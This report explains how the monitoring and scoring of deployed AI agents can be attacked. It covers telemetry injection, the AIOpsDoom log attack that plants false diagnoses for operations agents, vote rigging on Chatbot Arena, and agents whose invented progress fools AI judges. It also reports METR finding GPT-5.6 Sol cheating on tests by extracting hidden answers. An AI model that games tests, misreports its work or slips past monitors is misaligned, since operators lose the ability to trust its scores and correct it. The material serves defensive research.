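# Attacks on the Evaluation and Monitoring of Deployed AI Agents

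## How deployed agents are measured and monitored, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or paying out money. The operator of a deployed agent is the organisation or team that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Operators seldom watch an agent work, because a busy agent handles more conversations than any team could read. Instead, they judge it by success scores, dashboards and the records that the surrounding software writes while the agent runs.

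Those records are telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself. A log is a time-stamped record of one event. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as error rate, cost or task success. A trace is the linked record of all steps in one task. An agent's trace can include prompts, model outputs and tool calls. An observability platform is software that collects, stores and displays telemetry and raises alerts.

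Most of the tools for measuring and monitoring agents come from ordinary server operations, where engineers designed them to catch faults such as slow pages and crashed databases. Attackers are harder to catch than faults because they can study the monitoring and work around it.

### One refund, from message to dashboard

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle customer service. A customer writes that a £40 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, reads the courier's delivery note, checks the shop's refund policy, calls a payment tool to return the £40, and replies to the customer.

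While this happens, the shop's code emits a trace, often using OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for generating, collecting and exporting telemetry that works with many vendors' products. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes a span as a record of one operation, with a name, timings and other fields, and a trace as one or more nested spans. The outermost span covers the whole refund, and it contains a span for each call to the language model and each use of a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to fields such as the agent's name and version, the conversation identifier, the model requested, the amount of text in and out, and the type of any error. These conventions are still in development, and TrueFoundry, a vendor in this market, advises companies that adopt them to pay attention to the version.

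The shop can see only the telemetry its code emits. Tool calls are likely to be missing, because application code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* encourages developers to add their own instrumentation for any tool call that automatic instrumentation misses. If nobody has instrumented the payment tool, the trace will contain no span for a £40 payment from the shop's account.

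The spans then go to a collector, such as OpenTelemetry's *Collector*, which processes them and sends them to one or more storage systems. Many operators sample on the way there, keeping only a fraction of traces or events to cut costs. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that in busy systems 1% of the data or less can often represent the rest very accurately, and suggests considering sampling from about 1,000 traces per second.

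How much the operator loses depends on when the sampler selects which traces to keep. Head sampling selects them at the start, typically using the trace's identifier and a fixed percentage. The outcome of the task is not yet known, so head sampling cannot guarantee that traces with errors are kept. Tail sampling selects traces by their content after all or most of their spans have arrived, so an operator can keep every trace that contains an error. However, the sampler has to hold a great deal of data in the meantime, sometimes across dozens or even hundreds of machines, and may fall back on a cruder method when it cannot keep up.

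Small samples can be enough to estimate averages, but they are much less reliable for catching rare events that matter individually. If the shop head-samples at 5% and a fraudster obtains ten refunds in ten separate conversations, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of the ten traces is kept. Tail sampling for errors might not help, because a fraudulent refund that causes no technical fault looks like healthy traffic.

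The remaining data goes to the observability platform. OpenTelemetry deliberately leaves storage and display to other tools, so the platform is a separate product with its own accounts and weaknesses, and it may belong to another company. A scorer then marks the task. The scorer may be a simple rule, such as that no refund may exceed the price of the order, or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores the work of another model or agent. The judge reads the conversation and a list of criteria, then returns a verdict such as "resolved correctly". The platform combines the verdicts into a metric, such as the share of refund requests that the agent handled correctly this week, and shows it on a dashboard. When the metric drops below a threshold, the person on duty receives an alert and opens the underlying traces.

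The shop also needs an audit log, which is kept to prove who accessed or changed what. It would show which account issued the refund and when, and which employee later opened the customer's conversation. Sampling is unsuitable for this log because it could drop the entry an investigator needs. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling when regulation prohibits dropping data and the operator has no low-cost way to store the unsampled data.

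### What an agent's trace contains

For an ordinary web request, the fields are short and routine. OpenTelemetry's example, a visit to a web shop, includes the request method, the page path, a status code of 200 for success, the visitor's network address and the browser name. An engineer can find most faults from such data without learning much about the visitor.

An agent's trace can hold the full chat history, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the arguments and results of every tool call. In the refund case, that means the customer's complaint in her own words, her address from the order record, and whatever the payment tool returned. If she pasted a password into the chat, or a tool returned an access key, the trace may contain that too. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI spans describe this content as sensitive and often large, and recommend that instrumentation leave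 it out unless the operator opts in. For production systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, they recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only references to it in the spans.

Operators still have a good reason to opt in to recording prompts and outputs. OpenObserve, which sells an observability platform, points out that an engineer can usually repair a slow database query without reading the data in it, but has to read the prompt and output to understand a bad answer from a model. A team is therefore likely to change the safe default after its first puzzling failure.

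Outsiders also write much of the text the agent reads, including the customer's complaint and the courier's delivery note. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction or as authoritative. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it works on as text in the same input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that receives a reply from a vendor's website telling it to skip the approval steps. A delivery note could do the same to the refund agent.

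The trace includes that text, so an AI judge that scores the refund also reads the customer's message and the courier's note, and can be tricked the same way. Ordinary server logs have the same problem, because a visitor's software supplies the requested path and the browser name. When an attacker uses ordinary inputs like these to get chosen text or values into telemetry, the attack is called telemetry injection. Agent traces give the attacker more room, since they may hold whole pages of outsiders' prose where a web log holds a line.

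### The MAESTRO list of threats

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Ken Huang, 2025) presents MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a method for anticipating how an agent system might fail. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that issues security guidance, published it in February 2025. Huang objected that older methods predate systems that act on their own. STRIDE, which Microsoft developed in the 1990s, covers tampering and denial of service well enough but has little on poisoned training data or on agents that interact with other agents.

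MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. Layer 5, evaluation and observability, is the monitoring path in the refund example. Huang lists six threats to this layer. The table puts them in the order they would occur along the path. The refund cases are illustrations.

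| Threat in MAESTRO | Point on the path | What it could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning observability data | Where code emits telemetry and the collector receives it | False entries arrive among genuine ones, and a wrongful refund looks routine |
| Denial of service on evaluation infrastructure | The collector and the scorer | Scoring stops under the load while the agent goes on paying refunds |
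| Compromised observability tools | The collector and the platform | Malicious code in the platform deletes traces, or copies them to an outsider |
| Data leakage through observability | The store and the dashboard | A badly configured dashboard exposes customers' messages |
| Manipulation of evaluation metrics | The scorer and its test cases | A supplier slants the test cases, and a poor agent gets a high score |
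| Evasion of detection | The rule that triggers an alert | The agent splits one large refund into several, each below the alert's limit |

Poisoned data and compromised tools can both make a dashboard show false information. Checking the platform's code would catch only compromised tools, because software fed poisoned data still works as designed. Huang describes leakage as the inadvertent result of misconfiguration, so unlike the other five threats, it needs no attacker.

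Prompt injection is not among the six because MAESTRO covers it under other layers. Guidance for MAESTRO assigns direct injection, through what a user types, to the foundation model, and indirect injection, through tools and workflows, to the agent framework. In practice, the same injected text can affect more than one layer, as when the courier's note misleads the agent and then the judge.

Huang's list covers possible threats but doesn't include how often they occur, and the framework leaves users to estimate each threat's likelihood and impact for their own systems. Bishop Fox repeats the six threats under the same names without adding evidence for them. Its scenario for that layer is a booking agent that sends employees' travel data to an outside vendor, so the data leaks through the agent's work rather than through its logs. Only tests and incidents can show which threats deserve money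 and attention.

Others have since extended the list. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* is part of a later playbook that builds on work by OWASP, a software security non-profit. It adds "observability overload", in which an attacker generates so many legitimate-looking entries that nobody investigates the revealing ones. It also includes actions that nobody can trace to an agent, and human reviewers who face more output than they can check. A companion page on MAESTRO's layers counts human review and audit trails as parts of Layer 5, so the reviewer is part of the system under attack, as the collector is. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June 2026, expands the scheme to ten layers and makes monitoring one of several layers that cut across the others. Huang was still using the seven-layer version in August 2026.

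### Four properties of a sound record

Real cases are easier to compare by what the operator lost than by which of the six threats occurred, because the threats overlap too much. Four properties cover most of these losses.

- **Integrity:** the record matches what happened and nobody has altered it. The shop loses integrity if the log shows a refund of £40 when £400 left the account.
- **Completeness:** the record contains every event that it should. An uninstrumented payment tool breaks completeness, as does a sampler that discards the only trace of a fraud.
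- **Availability:** the operator can reach the record, and the scores and alerts that depend on it, in time to act. A platform that runs six hours behind has failed on this count even if every entry eventually arrives.
- **Confidentiality:** only people with permission can read the record.

Security specialists usually name confidentiality, integrity and availability, and treat completeness as part of integrity. This report treats completeness separately because a log can contain only true entries and still be missing an important one.

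The four failures also differ in how easily an operator can notice them. If the dashboard goes blank, the operator knows something is wrong. If a score is false, an entry is missing, or an outsider has copied the trace store, the dashboard still looks normal. Improving one property can also harm another. The shop could record everything to make its records complete, but a leak would then expose more data, and recording would cost more.

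Evasion fits the scheme least well, because the fault can lie in the rule applied to the record rather than in the record itself. If the agent splits a £400 refund into ten of £40, the record of all ten may be accurate, complete, available and private, and still trigger no alert.

### Outside attackers, insiders and agents

An outside attacker starts without an account at the shop. He can still write to the agent, flood it with requests, steal an employee's password, or tamper with software that the shop installs from a supplier.

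An insider already has legitimate access. An engineer who can change the sampling rate can keep a class of events out of the store without altering any entry, and a manager whose bonus depends on the success score has a motive to loosen the judge's criteria. Insiders can also cause harm by accident. Bishop Fox includes honest staff in its threat model because typing errors and mismatched date formats cause trouble too. A wrong collector setting can lose data just as sabotage can.

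The agent itself is the third possible source. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations now begin their threat modelling by assuming that their own agents are insider threats. The Cloud Security Alliance also describes compromised agents, which hold valid credentials and work at machine speed, as insider threats. An outsider may be controlling the agent in those cases, but an agent can also do damage with no attacker present, while pursuing a task its operator set. *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (Huang, 2026) examines real incidents in which agents under evaluation attacked outside organisations, and notes that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's evaluation monitoring detected anything.

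An agent has one advantage over other insiders because it writes part of its own record. The model wrote the message "I have refunded £40" in the refund trace, and may have done so even if the payment did not go through. The payment provider's log comes from a system the agent does not control, so an operator has to check the message against that log to find out what happened to the money.

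## Falsified scores: success rates, public votes and AI judges

A success rate can be wrong if the reports behind it are false, and those reports may come from people the operator has no reason to trust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries (packages of ready-made code) by how often programs that use them run successfully. An attacker carries out a telemetry injection with false values instead of false text, reporting failures for secure libraries and successes for a malicious one. The malicious library then appears more reliable, so the agent recommends it to other users.

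### False reports about a software library

Zhang and colleagues give no figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safe library succeeds in 95% of runs. A malicious library has succeeded in 40 of 50 runs (80%), each from a different customer, so the agent picks the safe one. The attacker then opens a single account and reports 950 successful runs that never happened. This raises the malicious library's rate to 990 of 1,000 (99%), and the agent switches to it.

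The attack works because the pooled rate gives every run equal weight, so whoever reports the most runs has the most influence. If the operator counted each account once instead, the attacker would add only one success to the 50 customers' results. The rate would be 41 of 51, or 80.4%, and the safe library would stay ahead.

That defence fails once the attacker has enough accounts. With k false accounts, the malicious library's rate is (40 + k)/(50 + k), which passes 95% when k reaches 151. Creating that many accounts is fairly easy if each needs only an email address, but much harder if each needs a payment card or a signed contract.

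The attacker needs even fewer false accounts if those accounts also report failures for the safe library. Suppose the safe library's 95% comes from 190 successes among 200 customers, and each false account reports one success for the malicious library and one failure for the safe one. The attacker then needs only 22 accounts, which bring the malicious library to 62 successes out of 72 (86.1%) and the safe one to 190 out of 222 (85.6%).

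Zhang and colleagues suggest three things to monitor:

- **Events sent and received.** A difference between what the client software sent and what the analytics system received can mean that someone altered or dropped events on the way.
- **Dominant sources.** One customer or access key may account for far too much of a metric, such as 90% of the failures reported for one tool.
- **Changes to the scoring rules.** Someone who can edit the rules can redefine success, for example by counting a "page not found" response as a success.

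The first check would miss the 950 false runs, because the attacker's client really sent 950 reports and the analytics system received them all. The second would catch them, since one account supplied 95% of the reports on that library, but it would miss 151 accounts that sent one report each. Zhang and colleagues, writing about the related problem of fake customer ratings, also suggest looking for surges from one region or range of network addresses, and for submissions at fixed intervals. Those checks might expose a script that runs 151 accounts, unless the attacker varies the timing and the addresses. The third check mainly helps against insiders.

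None of these checks proves that a reported run happened. The operator could learn more by running both libraries on its own test programs, where customers can't inflate the result. Even an accurate success rate would be a poor measure of safety, because a malicious library can do its advertised job perfectly while stealing data.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Public rankings of AI models that rely on strangers' votes have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The rankings influence which models people use and how much developers earn, so developers have a reason to cheat.

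The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. If models A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a voter prefers A is e^a/(e^a + e^b). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The software finds the scores that best fit all the votes together, so a vote between two other models can change A's rank. For example, if B is just above A, a false vote for a third model over B lowers B's score, and A may overtake it.

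Two studies from January 2025 tested how easily an attacker could exploit this. Both teams had warned the platform in 2024. They ran their attacks on copies of about 1.7 million past votes, so the attacks did not affect the live rankings.

Researchers at Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions worked with the site's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They first needed a way to tell which model had written an anonymous answer. Models differ in their choice of words, and with suitable prompts, a simple classifier trained on those differences could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested. The simulated attacker voted for or against that model whenever the classifier detected it, and otherwise did not vote.

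| Simulated change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the paper's text, moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but its results range from 126, for the lowest-ranked model tested, to 3,125. The third-ranked model was the hardest to move down, partly because it already had 77,509 votes, compared with 19,307 for the fourth-ranked model. The attacker also needed roughly 60 prompts for each vote because the chosen model appeared so rarely. A defender could look for this pattern, since few honest visitors submit thousands of prompts while hardly ever voting.

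*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that wastes fewer prompts. The attacker identified every model and voted in every contest, choosing whichever result most helped the target. With 20,000 new votes, this raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in contests that included the target. Models still rose five or six places when the attacker voted only in contests without the target. In some cases a few hundred votes were enough to improve a rank. Min and colleagues count every contest as a vote, so their vote totals are comparable to the other study's prompt totals. That study needed at least 9,000 prompts for any change in rank.

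The ten-place gain assumes the attacker always knows which models are competing. A more realistic simulation used 25 models and a classifier that sometimes made mistakes. The average gain was five places for an attacker with access to past votes and three for one who could see only the public scores.

### Defences and later changes at Arena

The 2025 study with Chatbot Arena's developers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, nearly all of it to train the classifier. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, so the real cost was higher. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from bots. With logins, the site can limit how many prompts each account submits, so an attacker has to obtain more accounts.

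Another proposal was to reject or discount votes on prompts that people had used before. The attacker would then have to train a classifier for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each. At that price, moving the fifth-ranked model to first would cost about $6,900 if only the 3,127 votes needed new prompts, and about $450,000 if all 206,000 prompts had to be new.

Detecting attackers by their voting patterns was less reliable. The researchers compared each account's votes with those of normal users, which exposed an attacker who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not one who followed the public ranking in those contests. The site could publish slightly inaccurate scores and watch for accounts that copied the errors, but this would also give honest readers a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who mixed in about 20% normal votes could cut detection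 accuracy to 20% and lose less than 15% of the gain in rank. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results, but even the strictest version left their attacker with a gain of six or seven places.

When the first study appeared, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. The two studies show that the method was vulnerable, but they are not evidence that anyone had rigged the site.

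The platform has since published more about how it ranks models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. Scores from pre-release tests stay preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Anyone can inspect the ranking code and part of the data, and a public log has recorded changes to the method since July 2025. Votes do not count towards the public rankings when visitors choose the models by name. Arena also ranks agents now, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records new entries on the Agent Arena leaderboard in October 2026.

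These rules make the ranking easier to audit, but the policy has no specific measure against coordinated voting. A model with 1,000 votes would probably be much easier to move up or down the ranking than one with 77,000. Arena now also shows a "rank spread", the range of ranks consistent with the statistical uncertainty in a model's score. This helps readers avoid taking small differences too seriously, but it offers little protection against fraud because the calculation treats all votes as honest. A large number of false votes would make the wrong score look more certain.

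In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in the ranking method by running simulations on about 100,000 public votes from the site, covering 55 models. Strategic voting raised some models by up to 20 places, and a gain of two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes. They also found attacks that need no false votes. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen rival moved one model from 19th to 4th, because the copies lost to that model but beat its competitors. An attacker can also submit prompts only in a language that the favoured model handles unusually well, and then vote honestly.

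Fleisig and colleagues argue that any Bradley-Terry ranking with open voting, prompts or entries is vulnerable, which could include operators' rankings of their own models or agents by customer votes. A private ranking is likely to have far fewer votes than Arena. If 2% of the votes were enough there too, someone could shift a ranking built on 5,000 votes with 100.

### AI judges and the agent's own account

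An AI judge needs no voters, but it usually reads text that the agent wrote. Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, and operators often give that reasoning to the judge to help explain what the agent was trying to do. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), by researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, tested what happens when the reasoning is misleading.

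The researchers used 800 records of agents working on websites, covering 659 tasks such as booking, shopping and looking things up. Each record contained screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. Another language model rewrote only the reasoning. Some rewrites only changed the tone, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. Others added false content, in which the agent claimed progress that had not happened, blamed website faults that did not exist, or redefined the task without saying so. Nine models that can read both text and images then judged whether the agent had succeeded.

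In one case, a user wanted a hotel stay starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked 31 March. The judge correctly marked the task as a failure. When given the rewrite, which described the agent as choosing the right date, the same judge marked the task as a success, although the recorded action was still 31 March.

The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of failed tasks that a judge marks as successful. Invented progress raised this rate the most. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it added 27.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 93.8%, which implies a rise from about 29% to 56%. Changes in tone alone typically added 5 to 10 points. Some newer judges were less affected. When the rewrite blamed the website, the rate rose by 7.5 points for o4-mini (from about 6% to 14%) and by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (from about 16% to 23%). The paper's headline figure of "up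 to 90%" is a relative increase, so it does not mean that judges passed 90% of failed tasks.

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 700 right. A judge that recognises every real success and wrongly passes 29% of failures would report a success rate of about 79%. If misleading reasoning led the judge to pass 56% of failures, it would report about 87%. The operator would see an improvement of eight points even though the agent had handled every request as before.

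*Gaming the Judge* also tested several remedies:

- **A warning.** Telling the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 7.5 points to 3.
- **A list of requirements.** Having the judge check a list of key points helped some models, but less consistently.
- **More computing.** Taking a majority vote over as many as 32 judgments, or giving the judge more room to reason, also reduced the errors. The gains sometimes shrank as the researchers spent more, and many false positives remained.
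- **Removing the reasoning.** This eliminates the text that misled the judges, but it also made them worse at recognising real successes, by as much as 13 points for o4-mini.

The judges that best resisted manipulation also tended to miss more real successes than the others. The researchers suspect that most of these remedies make judges stricter without helping them tell real progress from false claims. An operator could therefore get a lower success rate that is no more accurate.

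The experiment does not show how often agents mislead judges in practice, because a separate model wrote the false reasoning after the tasks were over. In a smaller test, the researchers ran two agents on 50 tasks and told one to sound confident and play down problems. Both had nearly the same true success rate, but two judges overstated the confident agent's rate by about 20 and 23 points. That agent was following instructions, so the test shows only that an agent can inflate its score while it works. All these tasks took place on websites that the agents could not alter. An agent that can edit files might also be able to change the evidence besides its reasoning.

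AI judges are also unreliable when they see too little evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply appeared to catch 34% to 76% of these faults. It could not have detected them, because it read the same text as in the correct runs, which it flagged just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these four types and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs.

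That result is strong, but it comes from a simple, artificial setting in which nobody was trying to deceive the judge. It suggests that the refund agent's judge should see the order record and the payment tool's response as well as the message to the customer. In *Gaming the Judge*, however, judges that saw the agent's actions and screenshots still often accepted its false account. Where a fixed rule can compare the payment with the order, the operator does not need a language model to check whether the amounts match.

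### METR's three figures for one model

Agents can also raise their scores by exploiting the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this length as how long a person would need, not how long the model runs.

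METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Agents elsewhere have attacked a real outside system to learn how they were scored.

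METR had to decide what to do with the runs in which it had detected cheating, and the answer changed the result enormously.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

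Every way of counting cheated tasks in a success rate creates a problem. Suppose an agent solves 600 of 1,000 tasks honestly, fails 200 and cheats on 200. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 75% if the operator leaves those tasks out. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the agent, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving the tasks out changes the mix of tasks being scored if the agent cheats more on some kinds than on others.

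That last problem was severe for METR. Without the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval reached 11,400 hours. All three figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating. If it missed some, even the 11.3-hour estimate counts some cheating runs as successes. METR adds that the instructions and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might cheat more or less often in another test.

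METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. A dashboard that showed only 11.3 hours, or only 270, would have hidden the disagreement over what counted as success. Operators could follow METR's example by showing, next to an agent's success rate, how many runs they suspect of cheating and how much the rate would change under each way of counting those runs.

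METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerously capable. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. Those scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

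## Planted log entries that steer operations agents

False scores mislead the people who decide how to respond to them. Some operators now leave part of that decision to an operations agent, an AI agent that reads telemetry to diagnose and repair computer systems. Suppose the shop with the refund agent uses one to maintain its website. When errors rise, an alert starts the agent. It reads the logs, names a cause, and either carries out a repair or recommends one to the engineer on call. An outsider who can get text into those logs may be able to choose which repair the agent carries out or recommends.

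Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested this with an automated attack called AIOpsDoom in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, which first appeared in August 2025 and was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. "AIOps" is the industry's name for using AI in IT operations. AIOpsDoom is a telemetry injection, like the false reports about software libraries, but the attacker plants words instead of success counts. It is meant to make the agent do something harmful, whereas the planted words in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) can persuade an AI analyst to dismiss a real attack.

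### How the planted text reaches the agent

The attacker doesn't know how the operator's systems work and can use only the public website, like any visitor. He can't edit the logs, so he has to get the application to write his text there. Triggering errors is the most reliable way to do this because engineers need to know what input caused a failure. A social network may log the username he enters when he tries to follow a user who doesn't exist, and a web server may log a requested address or a browser name.

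The attack has four steps:

1. **Finding inputs.** A program browses the site and lists the places where a visitor can submit something, such as a login form, a search box or a shopping basket.
2. **Causing errors.** A second program sends faulty requests to those places, putting the attacker's text in the fields it can change. It does not know which fields the application records, so it tries widely. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 pieces of telemetry containing the text.
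3. **Starting the agent.** The same burst of errors can set off an alert. In the main tests, the alert required more than 100 web errors within 60 seconds.
4. **Supplying the diagnosis.** The agent investigates the errors, finds the text and accepts it as the explanation.

The planted text contains a false cause that would explain the errors and a harmful repair for it. In one run, the false cause was web server software too old for the site's encryption settings, and the repair was an upgrade from a package source that the attacker controlled. The attacker's own requests had caused the errors. The agent checked network and memory metrics first, then opened the web server's logs, found the text and recommended the upgrade. It also looked up the server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and included it in the diagnosis. This correct detail made the false diagnosis more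 convincing.

### Why log formatting and filters miss it

Older log injection attacks often forge entries by breaking the log's format. For example, an attacker puts a line break in a username so that the text after it looks like a separate entry. Software can prevent this by encoding line breaks or by storing the username in its own field. AIOpsDoom does not need to break out of the field, because the language model reads the text inside it. An English sentence is a strange username, but software can log it in the correct format and accurately record that no such user exists.

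The log is still an accurate record, because someone really did submit that username, but the text it quotes is false. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes a system for investigating intrusions, argues that such systems should therefore treat telemetry as untrusted input.

AIOpsDoom also differs from a plain prompt injection, which tells the model to ignore its instructions. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard injections of that kind, followed by the same sort of harmful repair that AIOpsDoom uses. They tested them on the combination of application, agent and model most vulnerable to AIOpsDoom, and none worked. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the text and diagnosed the errors itself.

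Developers have trained models to resist plain injections, which try to replace the agent's task. AIOpsDoom instead keeps the task unchanged and offers the agent an easy way to finish it, which the paper calls "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking normally means that a model exploits a flaw in how its goal was set, but here the attacker deliberately creates the shortcut.

Commercial filters did no better than the agents. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which both look for injected instructions, missed every planted text. DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean input. One likely reason they missed so many is that advice to upgrade a server looks like ordinary operations work, unlike a command such as "ignore your instructions".

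### Success rates in the AIOpsDoom tests

The researchers used AIOpsLab, a set of test systems for operations agents. They attacked a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service, each made up of many smaller programs. They tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 (2025). In each trial, the attacker tried to make the agent carry out one of three harmful repairs: adding a malicious package source, downgrading software to a version with a known flaw, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. The paper reports an average success rate of 90%, although its separate count of 20 failed runs implies 88.9%.

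The attack's success rate varied most by application, at 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel service. On the hotel service, outsiders could write only into traces that recorded web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the text. The shop produced more telemetry that outsiders could not influence, so its agent was less likely to come across a planted entry. The attack succeeded less often against the newer model, at 84% for GPT-4.1 compared with 96% for GPT-4o.

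Starting the agent on a schedule instead of in response to an alert does not prevent the attack. With scheduled starts, AIOpsDoom still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant pairing.

A trial counted as a success if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted, so the 90% success rate does not measure how often an engineer would have approved the repair. An AI judge decided whether the two matched, and a manual check of 20 verdicts found no mistakes. The test systems had no genuine faults, so the agent had few other explanations to consider. A live system with a real fault and far more logs might be harder to attack, but an attacker could keep trying until one attempt worked.

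### How AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text

Nobody has found a reliable general defence against prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues argue that operations agents are easier to defend because software writes most telemetry in predictable formats. Their defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text from the telemetry before the agent reads it. The first three steps of AIOpsShield take place before the agent goes into service.

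1. **Mark the inputs.** The operator runs AIOpsDoom's own programs against the application, with a harmless marker word in place of the attack text. Engineers can add any inputs that the programs missed.
2. **Find the marker.** AIOpsShield searches the logs, metrics and traces. Wherever the marker appears, an outsider can write.
3. **Build templates.** For each entry with the marker, AIOpsShield makes a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. A language model writes the templates for free-form logs, and a program tests them on random strings. The field that held the marker becomes untrusted.
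4. **Replace the text.** Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares the data it requests with the templates. It replaces the contents of untrusted fields with neutral placeholders and passes on the rest.

An entry about a failed login might then list "User#12" as not registered, in place of the sentence the attacker entered as the username. The agent still sees the time and the type of error. The same username always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can tell whether 500 failures involved one username or 500 different ones. The original entry stays in the store for human investigators.

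AIOpsShield produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel service. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. However, the defence used the same programs as the attack to find writable fields, so the test was unlikely to reveal any field those programs miss. An attacker who found such a field could still get text through.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but expect the defender to know the application better than the attacker. They also accept that the defence may fail on entries without a regular structure. Operators would need to repeat the setup when a new release adds error messages. AIOpsShield covers only telemetry, so it offers no protection if an attacker tampers with one of the agent's tools.

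### Whether diagnosis needs what users wrote

AIOpsShield is useful only if an agent can diagnose faults without text from outsiders. RSAC, the security organisation whose laboratory took part in the research, says this is not obvious and needed testing. The researchers had a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 attempt each of 12 tasks three times with the defence and three times without it, with no attacks. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it.

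A difference of one run could easily be chance, but the test was too narrow to settle the question. On five of the 12 tasks, the agent failed every time with or without the defence, so those tasks could not reveal any loss. All 12 also came from two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and an unregistered database user, and an agent can diagnose both without knowing what customers typed.

Other faults depend on the exact text a customer sends. Suppose the shop's payment form crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe. An agent that saw only placeholders would see payments fail for many customers with no visible cause. If a newsletter contains a misspelt link, the page address in the error log is the main clue, and AIOpsShield might hide that too. An engineer could still find the answer in the original logs. The defence might also pass on safe facts about the hidden text, such as its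 length or whether it contains punctuation, but the operator would have to test whether those facts are enough to diagnose the fault.

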